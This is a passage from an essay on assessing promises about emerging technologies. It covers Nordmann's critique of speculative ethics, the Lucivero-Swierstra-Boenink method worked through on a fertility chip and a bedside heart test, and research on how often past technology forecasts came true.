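The critics may have a stake in the future they discuss. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post on Nordmann's argument, notes that some of the people most prone to if-and-then reasoning have a strong intellectual or emotional interest in the outcome. Money can matter too. The US National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University to study nanotechnology and society, and Urueña concedes that scholars who help to govern a much-hyped technology benefit from the same visions that made it seem worth governing. This doesn't make their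 work wrong, but it gives them a reason, like the engineers in the membrane story, to avoid stressing that the technology may come to nothing.

The term "criti-hype" has the same weakness as Intemann's definition of hype, because it applies only if the promoter's claims are inflated. A critic who warned in 2005 that cameras would soon identify wanted people in a crowd was repeating what the vendors said, and the vendors turned out to be broadly right. The term works best for products that somebody has already tested and found to fall short of their promoters' claims.

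### The case for speculating anyway

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, accepted part of Nordmann's criticism but argued that speculation still has a place in thinking about future technologies, on two conditions. Writers must make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on, so that readers can separate what researchers have established from what the writer assumes. They also should not call the result applied ethics, which is supposed to guide actual decisions. Grunwald calls it explorative philosophy instead. On this view, a discussion of mind-reading machines can help people understand why they value private thoughts, but it can't determine which rule a regulator should write.

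The two men disagree less than they first appear to. Nordmann had himself defended thought experiments such as Descartes' evil demon, which deceives us about everything we perceive. He wrote that philosophers take the demon seriously enough to learn from it without believing in it. He was also happy for people to discuss imagined societies as proposals they might like or dislike, provided nobody presented them as predictions. With his colleague Arie Rip, he later asked for "reality checks" on the more speculative visions. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether audiences will treat exploratory work as exploratory. A newspaper may report an essay as a warning even if the philosopher who wrote it carefully described it as exploration.

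Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, drew on the history of environmental ethics to give a more positive defence. She argued that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. These are real benefits, but they do not answer Nordmann's charge, because a single speculative essay could improve its readers' thinking about privacy and also leave them with an exaggerated idea of what brain interfaces can do.

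Another way to keep the discussion without taking the future for granted is to study present expectations about it. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, argued that bioethicists had often examined a possible future as though it already existed, when they should have examined the expectations driving research and public debate. Anyone can ask who holds those expectations and why.

### One imagined future, used in four ways

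Urueña built on replies like these. He argued that Nordmann had defined anticipation too narrowly, as an attempt to know what will happen, and described four ways of using an imagined future. For example, a data-protection authority might hear about mind-reading implants and wonder what to do.

If an authority uses the future predictively, it commissions a forecast. The forecasters report that implants will probably decode silent thoughts by 2040, and the authority drafts a law to be ready in time. The law's value depends almost entirely on the forecast being right.

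A strategic approach starts with a future to reach or avoid and works back to the present. The authority might decide that no employer should ever have access to a worker's brain signals, and then list what it would need to get there, such as a technical standard and a rule on consent. Companies and governments have planned like this since the 1950s, and the oil company Shell's scenarios are a well-known example.

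In exploratory use, the authority invites patients, engineers and trade unionists to write several different futures. In one, implants remain a medical aid. In another, cheap headsets that estimate attention spread through offices. In a third, the signals prove too noisy and the companies give up. Nobody has to say which future is most likely. The participants find out what they would want in each case, where they disagree, and how much is still undecided.

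The fourth approach, which Urueña calls critical-hermeneutic, interprets and critiques the prediction itself. The authority would obtain a document such as the workshop minutes and ask who wrote it, what they assumed and whom it helps. It would find that the forecast rested on two figures and came from a meeting about the interfaces' potential benefits. It would also find an assumption that communicating with a device by concentrating hard could develop into something like natural speech.

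Nordmann's objections apply most strongly to the predictive use. The authority has treated one future as settled, may have neglected the devices already in hospitals, and could easily believe it has the matter under control. Urueña finds that the objections partly apply to the strategic use too, because a fixed target can also make the future look settled and limit attention to whatever bears on the target. They apply less to exploration, but it still takes some things for granted. For example, all three futures above are about reading the brain, and none is about stimulating it. Urueña concludes that the critical approach largely avoids the objections and that the others should start from it. He adds that the scholars of responsible innovation whom Nordmann criticised had already rejected prediction as their method.

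This is a good answer to the claim that all anticipation is misguided, but it is less reassuring about what happens outside academic discussion. The four uses depend on people's attitude to a scenario, which can change when the scenario reaches a new audience. For example, a minister might take a story that the unionists wrote to explore their options and quote it as a prediction. Even a critical study can add to the attention a vision receives, especially if readers remember the vision and forget the criticism.

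The authority also can't avoid prediction altogether. The critical approach can expose a weak forecast, but a regulator with one vacancy must still decide whether to hire an expert on brain implants or on phone tracking. That choice depends partly on which technology will matter in the next few years. Urueña's own example of prediction is taking an umbrella because rain is forecast, which is sensible if the forecast is good enough.

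### When does discussion make a future more credible?

Van Lente uses "hype" to mean a surge of attention and expectation. In that sense, critics add to hype almost automatically, because every conference on mind-reading draws more attention to it. Nordmann makes the stronger claim that discussing the technology makes people more confident it is coming.

Nordmann's best evidence is a *Guardian* article by Madeleine Bunting from January 2006. It described people thirty years later, with a life expectancy of 110, routinely using memory enhancements and brain implants. "Sound far-fetched?" Bunting asked. "It's anything but." She wrote that this was the most conservative of a range of scenarios that had "prompted fierce debate in the US" and were occupying scientists around the world. Nordmann pointed out that she had not based this assessment on consultations with cognitive scientists or medical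 researchers. She offered the debate itself as a reason to believe the prediction, which is the effect he feared.

But one journalist's reasoning does not show how readers respond. Bunting may have believed in the implants before she heard of any debate, and her readers may have dismissed the idea. The rest of Nordmann's evidence has the same limitation. He shows convincingly that ethicists and journalists drop the "if", but not that this made audiences more credulous or led funders to pay more. Urueña's analysis is theoretical too, and he says that judging the value of anticipation requires studying how people carry it out. He also notes that the learning these exercises are supposed to produce is often poorly monitored.

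Until there is better evidence, we can only reason about where the effect is likely. It should be strongest when the audience knows little about the technology and speakers who seem expert go straight to its consequences. If a panel of distinguished lawyers debates who owns the thoughts that an implant records, many listeners will assume that implants record thoughts. The effect should be weaker if someone who builds the devices first tells the panel which steps are missing. It should be weakest for stories presented as fiction and for discussions that end by rejecting the technical claim. People who can try a product themselves, as they could with ChatGPT, have less need to rely on a panel.

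An experiment could test much of this. Researchers would give one group of readers a plain description of a proposed brain implant, a second group the same description followed by an ethical debate about it, and a third group the description, the debate and a list of the breakthroughs the implant still needs. All three groups would then estimate the chance that such a device will be on sale in twenty years. If Nordmann is right, the second group should give higher estimates than the first. If the third group's estimates matched the first group's, ethicists could continue their debates and would only need to add the list.

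## How does the Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink toolbox work?

In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) asked ethicists to help find out which breakthroughs a technology still needs, which has to be done before an ethicist can tell an audience about them. Three researchers in Toronto had warned in 2003 that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009 the subject had its own journal and more than 100 papers, and Nordmann and Rip thought ethicists had gone too far, for the reasons Nordmann had given in 2007. Nordmann had also given examples of neglected technologies, and they added remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change how people deal with their doctors and hospitals.

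Nordmann and Rip called for "reality checks", which meant discussing the quality of a promise before debating its consequences. For example, nanomedicine promised to improve diagnosis by collecting more data, and ethicists had worried that doctors would diagnose diseases they could not treat. Nordmann and Rip wanted somebody to ask first whether the data would help doctors diagnose anything, because a measurement is of little use until researchers have linked it causally to a disease. They also advised ethicists to study particular devices, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions even though both count as nanotechnology.

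Lucivero and colleagues accept the advice about particular devices but amend the reality check in two ways. First, they treat a promise as rhetoric composed to persuade a particular audience, so an assessor can ask why that audience finds it credible and what it would need to know to change its mind. Second, they divide a promise into three claims: feasibility (the device will work as described), usability (people and institutions will adopt it and use it as intended) and desirability (the result will meet a real need). Nordmann and Rip's reality check mostly addresses feasibility.

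Their main example is a "fertility chip" that Loes Segerink developed as a doctoral student at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The university announced it in February 2010 under the headline *Reliable Home Fertility Test in Sight* (2010). More than 10,000 Dutch couples a year sought help conceiving, and the usual first step was a sperm analysis in a specialised laboratory, which often had to repeat the test two to five times. The chip would let men test themselves at home, which the university expected to be less awkward, more reliable and probably cheaper for insurers. The man would see only that the test had worked, and a gynaecologist would tell him the result in person.

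### Following the claim into the laboratory

The chip counts sperm cells as they flow through a narrow channel past a pair of electrodes. Each cell briefly changes the electrical resistance, producing a peak in the signal. Dividing the number of peaks by the volume of fluid gives the concentration. Suppose the chip counts 2,000 peaks in what it registers as 0.1 microlitres, which gives 20 million cells per millilitre. If only 0.08 microlitres actually passed the electrodes, the true figure is 25 million and the man's result is a fifth too low. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why Lucivero and colleagues asked how the need to handle such tiny quantities of fluid would affect what the researchers could expect of the chip.

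The engineers know most about whether the chip will work, but they also have a stake in the answer. So the assessor first establishes who is speaking, to whom, and what the speaker hopes to gain. In this case, a university was telling the general public about research funded by a Dutch technology foundation. The university stressed that the device would be reliable and compact. It also admitted that the chip did not yet measure how well sperm swim or what shape they are, both of which matter for fertility. Further research would have to establish whether a chip could measure them, it said.

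Lucivero and colleagues include this admission among the techniques of persuasion, because a problem sounds less serious when it comes with a plan for solving it. That is a fair observation, but an assessor could take it too far. If boasting and candour both count as strategy, nothing a scientist says in public can count in her favour. Studying the rhetoric helps an assessor decide which claims to check, but it doesn't replace checking them.

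The places to look are scientific journals, where researchers have to convince their peers, and laboratories, where the doubts are still visible. For instance, the release mentioned that Segerink had added tiny balls to the fluid and that the chip could distinguish them from sperm. A sceptical reader would want to know whether it could also distinguish sperm from the other cells in semen, and would have to consult the scientific article or the researchers. Lucivero and colleagues also recommend consulting several experts and confronting them with one another's views. Specialists disagreed about the best reference values for semen quality, so even a perfect count would not establish whether a man was fertile.

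The researchers' own claims for the chip were more modest than the headline. They considered it accurate compared with other devices for a first check, but not accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests or to give a usable result from one measurement. It would therefore need repeated testing, which the university had presented as a drawback of the existing method. Repeating a test is easier at home, so the promise still holds in a weaker form, with the chip as a convenient first check before the laboratory tests.

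MacKenzie found that the producers of knowledge are less certain of it than its users, which is a good reason to visit the producers. But laboratories have strategies too, and Lucivero and colleagues say only that the setting is "less tainted" by them. Lucivero and Boenink also worked at the University of Twente, which probably made access easier. But an assessor may find it awkward to publish an unwelcome verdict on nearby colleagues.

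### Writing out the day of the test

A device that works in the laboratory may depend on people behaving in ways they never will. Sociologists of technology use the word "script" for the roles and actions that engineers take for granted when they design a device. Lucivero and colleagues call the script of a device that does not exist yet a "fictive script". The assessor recovers it by asking practical questions, such as how the man gets the chip, how many samples he gives, what the gynaecologist does when he brings the device in, and when she may rely on the result.

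The answers go into a "thick description", a term from anthropology for an account of a practice detailed enough to show what the actions mean to the people involved. The description for the fertility chip might start with a man collecting the device from a pharmacy because his doctor suggested it. Over the next month he gives several samples at home, but each time the screen shows only that the test has worked, so neither he nor his partner knows whether anything is wrong. He then takes the device to a gynaecologist, who has to decide whether to act on readings taken without supervision.

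The assessor shows this description to gynaecologists, nurses, laboratory chemists and patients, in interviews or workshops. The format comes from constructive technology assessment, in which developers and future users meet while the design can still change. A chemist might point out that untrained people will mishandle the samples. An insurer might refuse to pay for a test that the laboratory has to repeat anyway. Such objections can end a plan, improve it, or lead people to use the technology for something else. Lucivero and colleagues suggested that resistance in medicine might encourage people to use the chip on bulls, whose fertility matters to buyers.

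For the fertility chip, they sketched this step but did not carry it out, so their paper doesn't show how much the doctors and patients would have added. People are also unreliable judges of their own future behaviour. A man who tells a workshop that he would never test himself in his bathroom may change his mind after a year of trying for a child. The professionals may give more useful answers, because they know the rules and routines the device would have to fit into.

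### What "good" means, and to whom

Promoters rarely argue that a technology's promised benefits are desirable, because they choose benefits that hardly anyone opposes, such as privacy, better care or lower costs. Lucivero and colleagues want the assessor to examine what these words mean before agreeing with them.

"Privacy" can mean that a man produces the sample alone, or that he controls who learns the result. The chip would let him produce the sample alone but wouldn't give him control over the result, since the gynaecologist would see it before he did. "Good care" can likewise mean an accurate diagnosis or a considerate procedure, and a test that is more comfortable but less accurate than the laboratory's improves the procedure at some expense to the diagnosis.

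The next step is to find out who would disagree. Engineers may care most about accuracy, doctors about control over the result, and patients about a device they can carry home. These priorities conflict when somebody has to decide whether the screen should display the sperm count. Patients could argue that they should be free to read it and skip the appointment, while doctors could argue that they are responsible for checking the test first. The university had settled the question in the doctors' favour, in a sentence that most readers would take for a technical detail.

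An assessor can also prepare for disputes that have not started. Swierstra and Rip had found that debates about new technologies tend to repeat the same arguments, so regularly that Lucivero and colleagues speak of a "grammar". For the chip, these patterns suggest future disputes about equality between men and women, medicine intruding into everyday life, and a decline in the quality of care.

The assessment so far relies on today's morality, which the technology may itself help to change, a process Lucivero and colleagues call techno-moral change. Their best example is the contraceptive pill, which contributed substantially to women's emancipation. By separating sex from procreation, it also weakened one of the main reasons people had given for condemning homosexuality. Anyone who assessed the pill in the 1950s by that decade's sexual morality would have used a standard that the pill was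 about to undermine.

A cheap home test could have a smaller effect of the same kind. At present, few people blame a man for leaving his sperm untested while his partner undergoes examinations. If a test sold to spare men embarrassment cost a few euros and took ten minutes, people might start to see taking it as a duty and think a man selfish for not doing so.

This closely resembles the speculation that Nordmann complained about, but the defence is that the assessor bases it on historical cases. The cases are a biased sample, though. Lucivero and colleagues list the telescope, the car, the pill and the mobile phone, all of which are famous partly because they changed how people lived. Nobody keeps a list of inventions that left morality unchanged. The examples show that technologies can change values, but to support their stronger claim that such change "is to be expected", Lucivero and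 colleagues would need to count how often it happens, which they did not do.

### Too bold about machines, too cautious about morals

Lucivero and colleagues concluded that feasibility claims are usually too bold, and that usability claims often are as well. They found desirability claims usually too conservative, because these present a future in which new machines leave people's values unchanged. An assessor therefore needs to be sceptical about the engineering and to imagine how values might change. Nordmann and Rip had asked for less speculation, but Lucivero and colleagues wanted more speculation about morality.

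Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink's account of rhetoric helps explain why promoters tie unfamiliar devices to familiar values. Audiences accept a statement more readily when it fits what they already believe. A promoter who has to persuade people that a chip can do a laboratory's work will not want to persuade them to accept new moral values as well.

The generalisation has fairly thin support. Lucivero and colleagues based it on two press releases about medical tests and on general lessons from history. It doesn't fit enthusiasts for radical life extension, who are bold in every respect and promise to overturn ordinary ideas about death and family. Its two halves also differ in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can see a missed launch date, but someone who says that a promise was too conservative has to show that values changed and that the technology helped to change them.

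### Who is entitled to call a promise implausible?

Lucivero and colleagues raise an objection to calling a claim plausible whenever its audience finds it credible. A promise that convinces everyone would then be plausible by definition, and an ethicist who objected would seem merely to belong to a different audience. They answer that each audience judges claims against its own knowledge and assumptions, and that an assessor can expose those assumptions by comparing audiences.

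They describe two ways of doing so. Horizontal broadening brings in more people and more sources, such as the laboratory chemist who knows how samples go wrong. Vertical broadening brings in history, including earlier promises, earlier changes in medical practice, and cases where people used a device in ways its designers never intended. In both, the assessor gives the audience information they would consider relevant and finds out whether the promise still convinces them. Patients who believe in the home test, for example, can listen to the chemist and then decide whether they still believe in it.

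This is a good reply as long as people converge once they have heard one another. If the engineers still believe in the chip and the chemists still don't, somebody has to decide whose judgement deserves more weight, and counting how many people are convinced will not help. Lucivero and colleagues do rank audiences by subject. They write that lay people may be badly placed to judge engineering, and that engineers may know too little to judge how society will respond. That is sensible, but it relies on who knows more about the question rather than on who is persuaded. Plausibility in their method is better understood as what would convince people who had heard the relevant evidence, and an assessor can be right about that when the actual audience is wrong.

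Another, more practical limit is that the method produces no score or probability. A funding agency that learns gynaecologists doubt the usability claim still can't tell whether the chip's chances are 10% or 40%. Lucivero and colleagues said they were not offering a full methodology, and their purpose was to prepare a better public debate. An agency that has to choose between projects could ask everyone at the workshop to write down a probability before leaving, so that it could at least score those estimates against the outcome later.

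The work is also slow. Assessing one chip takes laboratory visits, interviews, workshops and some historical research, and an agency with 200 applications cannot do that for each. Nordmann's point about scarce attention applies to assessors too. An assessor could start with the questions about speaker, audience and script, which take only an afternoon at a desk, and save the rest for promises that involve a lot of money or possible harm. Broad promises are a harder problem. Someone who promises that nanotechnology will bring the next industrial revolution has named no laboratory to visit or user to interview, so an assessor would first have to break the promise into promises about particular devices.

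### What Lucivero's book added

Lucivero developed the method in a 2016 book, *Ethical Assessments of Emerging Technologies*. In one of its chapters, *Scenarios as "Grounded Explorations"*, she proposes turning a finished analysis into stories and discussing them with the technology's developers. She designed two such exercises. One was for the makers of the Nanopil, a swallowable device for detecting signs of bowel cancer. The other was for researchers at Arizona State University who were developing Immunosignatures, a test that looks for early signs of disease in the immune system.

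The American researchers hoped that people who could see their own immune signature would take charge of their health. In one of Lucivero's scenarios, a patients' website offers the test free to its members, and smokers who compare their results encourage one another to quit. Then a 19-year-old from Ohio arrives at a hospital in a coma, severely malnourished after eating only fruit to see how her signature would change. Later the state of California offers poor people public health cover if they test themselves every week, and a woman who ignored a message to visit a clinic turns out to have cancer.

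Over the course of the story, the developers' own word, "empower", comes to mean something they may not want. Testing is a freedom in the early episodes, but by the end it is a condition of receiving medical care. A list of ethical concerns would probably have included coercion too, but an item on a list is easier for developers to dismiss than a patient whose situation follows from their own plans.

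The scenario uses exact dates from 2012 onwards and real institutions such as the Food and Drug Administration, and its researchers establish in 2020 what a healthy signature looks like. It assumes for the sake of the story that the science succeeds, and readers outside the workshop could mistake it for a forecast. Two exercises, in different countries and about different devices, are also too few to show whether such discussions lead developers to change a design.

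### What became of the fertility chip

In October 2011, shortly before Segerink defended her doctorate, Nanowerk's *To swim or not to swim* (2011) reported that the chip could also measure how well sperm swim. The home kit was still in the future, and seven years later the interview *Nano pioneer Loes Segerink* (2018) still described it as a research project. Segerink is now a full professor, and her profile page, University of Twente's *prof.dr.ir. Loes Segerink*, describes a plan to bring the technology to the veterinary market first, through a spin-off called Cellanyzer, and eventually to develop a home test for people. According to University of Twente's *What if fertility testing were as easy as a pregnancy test?*, by July 2025 the team was using pig sperm in its animal trials and some of the chips were being developed into test kits, but home testing was still a goal, fifteen years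 after the university had declared it "in sight".

The analysis fits this history fairly well. A visit to the laboratory in 2010 would have given a reason to doubt the headline, and the profile mentions reliability as an example of the new demands of moving research into practice. But it does not give the cause of the delay, which could equally have been money or regulation. Other companies have meanwhile sold home sperm tests that work in different ways, so men's reluctance was probably not the main obstacle.

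Although animals are now the first market, the remark about bulls is better evidence for the value of talking to developers than for foresight. Bulls were one possibility among several, and Lucivero and Boenink may have heard about breeders' interest from the engineers at their own university.

The promised benefit has also changed. In 2010, the university offered men privacy so they could avoid an embarrassing visit. In 2025, Segerink objected to the embarrassment itself. "It shouldn't be uncomfortable to talk about fertility," she said, and she complained that most testing still centred on women even though roughly half of fertility problems have a male cause. Lucivero and colleagues had expected this argument about equality. It is hard to tell from one researcher's statements whether it reflects a change in morals or only a better pitch.

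### What became of the bedside heart test

Lucivero and colleagues quoted the Philips announcement alongside the chip but did not apply their whole method to the device, so a comparison means applying their questions in hindsight. The feasibility claim came true, though late. *Cardiac troponin at the point of care*, a review, reports that in several observational studies bedside troponin tests identified patients at low risk of a heart attack as well as laboratory tests did.

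The usability claim assumed that if a nurse tested the blood at the bedside, the doctor would get the answer sooner and the patient would move on sooner. Thulin, Jordalen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effectiveness of Point-of-Care High-Sensitivity Troponin Testing in the Emergency Department*, using the Atellica VTLi, the successor to Philips's device. At a hospital in Bergen, Norway, they randomly assigned 1,494 patients with a possible heart attack to the bedside test or the central laboratory. The median time to a first result was 36 minutes in the bedside group and 68 minutes in the laboratory group, but the median stay in the department was 174 minutes and 180 minutes respectively. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gain of less than 15 minutes would not matter.

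The rest of the procedure took up the lost half hour. Both groups gave a second blood sample an hour after the first. The researchers had to set cautious thresholds for the bedside test, and it left 51% of patients neither cleared nor flagged as high risk, compared with 28% for the laboratory test. The department also received a laboratory result for 30% of the bedside group, which suggests that doctors did not always rely on the bedside test.

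*WESTCOR-POC* (2024), an American College of Cardiology news item about the same trial, came out a year before the full paper. The test "Could Reduce Time in ERs", according to its headline, but the text limited this to some patients. A reader who had learned from the fertility chip case to ask who is making a claim, and to whom, would have waited for the full paper.

The same team then looked for conditions under which the test did save time. Thulin, Myrmel and colleagues (2026), in *Modifiers of the effectiveness of point-of-care troponin testing and determinants of concordance*, found a saving of about 14 minutes among patients whose doctors had followed the protocol in deciding whether to admit them, and none among the rest. Doctors discharged only 66% of the patients who qualified for discharge under the protocol. They were especially likely to keep patients in whom they suspected another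 serious illness, which seems reasonable. But the researchers tested twenty factors and only following the protocol passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty tests.

*Emergency department use of a high-sensitivity point-of-care troponin assay* reported a much better result from a large emergency department in New Zealand, where the average stay was 32 minutes shorter in the eight weeks after the hospital introduced the same device than in the eight weeks before. The study had no random assignment, so something else may have improved in those weeks, although the researchers changed nothing else in the procedure. The device also had less time to save in Norway, where the laboratory already reported most results within an hour.

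A thick description written in 2010 could have revealed much of this. Somebody who followed a patient with chest pain through three hours in an emergency department would have seen that the laboratory was only one of several things the patient was waiting for. A doctor asked what she would do with a result after 36 minutes might well have said she would wait for the second sample. The description would not have predicted 6 minutes in Bergen or 32 in New Zealand, but would have shown that the answer depended on the hospital.

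As for desirability, Philips and bioMérieux had promised better outcomes for patients. Thulin and colleagues found no difference within 30 days in heart attacks, deaths or urgent operations to restore blood flow, but the trial was not large enough to rule out a small difference.

### The method as a list of questions

An assessor who has a press release and some time could work through the following questions in order.

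1. Who is making the promise, to whom, and what do they want from that audience?
2. Which sentences say that the device will work, which say that people will use it, and which say that the result will be good?
3. What do the people who run the experiments doubt, and on what do independent experts disagree?
4. What does each person have to do, step by step, for the device to deliver its benefit?
5. Do the people who would have to take those steps believe the description, and what else would have to change?
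6. What exactly do words such as "privacy" or "better care" mean here, and who would lose by them?
7. Which arguments from debates about earlier technologies are likely to return?
8. How might the technology change what people expect of one another?
9. Who has not yet heard the promise but knows something that bears on it, and what happened to similar promises in the past?

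## How often have technological promises come true?

An assessor needs a base rate, which is the share of similar past promises that came true. If 20 of 100 comparable devices reached the market, the base rate is 20%. That is a sensible first estimate of the next device's chances, before the assessor examines the device itself.

Researchers who checked whether past technological promises came true have reported success rates from 1% to 89%. Some of that range reflects real differences between fields, but much of it comes from the researchers' choices about which promises to include and what to count as success, so an assessor who uses one of these rates also relies on those choices.

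### A hundred and one medical promises

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) selected 101 articles published in six major basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. They chose articles with a clear statement that the work held promise for a new treatment or means of prevention. They then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002, about twenty years later.

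Twenty-seven of the 101 had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 to a trial with favourable results. Regulators had licensed five, but doctors used only one of them extensively.

The 2002 cut-off probably leaves out a few later successes, but perhaps not many, because a finding that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one afterwards. Most scientists who write that a molecule might treat a disease are not forecasting a licence within twenty years, so it would be unfair to say that 96 of the papers were wrong. But a patient who reads about the molecule in a newspaper may well take the claim as a forecast, and 5% is the useful figure for that patient.

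Findings moved into human trials about eight times as fast when at least one author worked in industry, although the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may have sped up the work with money and experience, or they may have joined the projects that were already closest to a drug. An assessor can treat an industry author as a good sign in either case, but a funder thinking of requiring every applicant to find an industrial partner would need to know which explanation is right.

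### Choosing what to compare with

A comparison class is the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate, and two sensible people can choose different ones. Suppose a laboratory reports a promising treatment and a company announces a randomised trial of it for next year. One assessor compares the treatment with all 101 findings, five of which led to a licence, and estimates its chance of a licence at 5%. Her colleague compares it with only the 27 findings that reached a randomised trial. These include all five that led to a licence, so he estimates 19%, nearly four times as high.

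Neither assessor has made a mistake. The new treatment has not reached a trial, so it doesn't quite belong with the 27, but it will probably reach one, unlike most of the 101. If the assessors agree on an 80% chance that the company goes ahead with a trial, they can multiply 80% by 19% to get about 15%.

Assessors should choose the class before they look at how its members turned out, and make sure it includes the failures. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but has fewer members, so a single success can change the answer. If one fewer of the 27 had been licensed, the success rate would have been 15% instead of 19%.

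A narrow class of technologies can also look more carefully selected than it is. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 treatments for acute stroke tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human tests had limited brain damage in animals about as much as those that went no further, so reaching human tests was not a sign of unusually good animal results.

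### The year 2000, as seen from 1967

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly scored forecasts that came with a date. In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to grade each forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

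About 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel gave its best grades to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were less than about 50% correct. Albright suggested that by 1967 computing already had a long trend of rising capability and falling cost, which the forecasters only had to extend. This fits the test drawn from Nordmann's remark about global warming, since Kahn and Wiener did best where they could point to something already under way.

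Whether 45% is a good score depends on how sure the forecasters were. It would be impressive for a list of predictions they thought unlikely, but they said in the book that they would probably endorse between 90% and 95% of these. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they were hugely overconfident, even after considering a charitable reading on which they meant only that most of the items had a good chance. They also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would accept even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred predictions more likely than that.

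### Whether and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was therefore right if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of the forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those that looked further. The drop is worse than it seems, because the rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts, from 11 months on either side for a three-year forecast to six years for a twenty-year one.

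Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen. Experts produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, even if the date was wrong. These results suggest asking experts whether a device will work and checking their dates against measured trends.

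The forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which is surprising given the example of the Philips blood test. But many forecasters are not raising money for what they forecast, so an assessor should hesitate to apply this result to a company's launch date.

### Weapons for 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much better record. They collected forecasts for about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, an army project and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. After removing vague statements, they had 81 forecasts. Ten senior US Army scientists graded these on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed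 its tests, or if someone was selling the system or using it, even experimentally.

The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-true forecasts count as misses). Together with Albright's result and Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, this is fairly consistent evidence that information technology is easier to forecast, though nobody has firmly established why.

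The overall figure of 0.76 deserves more caution. Testing a system shows only that it is feasible, and the armed forces may not have bought it or found it useful. The list also contained opposing forecasts. One said that lasers on aircraft would shoot down other aircraft, and another said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, so at least one of them was likely to count as correct whatever happened. Kott and Perconti's highest figure, 89%, counts every forecast in an area that has advanced and still attracts research money, even if the forecast itself has not come true.

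Kott was the chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, so they had a professional interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research budgets. They repeated the result for NATO readers as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). Other people who also worked for the Army assigned the grades.

### One blood test under two rules

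The Philips test shows how much the scoring rule matters. Fye and colleagues' rule counts the May 2016 launch as a miss, because it allows a promise made in January 2010 for the end of 2013 to be only about 14 months late.

Now suppose the companies had cautiously promised the test for 2020. Kott and Perconti's judges would have called the forecast entirely true because Philips had put the product on sale by then, even though it ended the project in 2018. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, the companies would have missed again because the product came too early. The margin on a ten-year forecast is three years, so a launch before 2017 does not count.

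Someone who quotes a hit rate should therefore say what counted as a hit. An investor with a loan to repay in 2014 needs a strict rule about dates, but a health ministry that wants to know whether bedside testing is worth following would learn more from a lenient one.

### Promises that never enter the count

All these figures describe promises that were specific enough to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives examples of forecasts that were and weren't. One forecast from 1972 was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370, so the forecast was slightly wrong. Another, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score that without first deciding how often a weather forecast may be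 wrong and still be reliable.

Vague promises may come true more often than precise ones, or less often, but we cannot find out by scoring them. This is a serious gap for anyone assessing emerging technologies, because the vaguest promises are often the most attractive.

Hit rates also mean little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster can be right every time by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 study that sorted 18 developments in mental health care into nine that would happen by 2011 and nine that would not. Thirteen of the 18 judgements (72%) were correct, which is close to the military result, but someone tossing a coin would have got nine right on average. Most old forecasts come without even this crude comparison. Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up to Fye and colleagues' work, restricted to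 long-range forecasts, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

Memory is even less reliable because of survivor bias, the tendency to judge a whole group by the members that remain visible. Isaac Asimov described the world of 2014 fifty years in advance, and when the year arrived the press widely praised his accuracy. Kott and Perconti point out that this praise was anecdotal. The many writers who had described 2014 badly got no such coverage. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they remember only the failures. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that forecasts, such as those of underwater cities, are generally far too optimistic, but adds that people underestimated computers and wireless telephones.

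Kott and Perconti also did not count the military technologies that existed by 2020 but did not appear in their five sources, which they call a profound limitation. An army that correctly foresees 76 out of 100 weapons can still lose to a weapon it did not foresee.

### Does the hype cycle predict anything?

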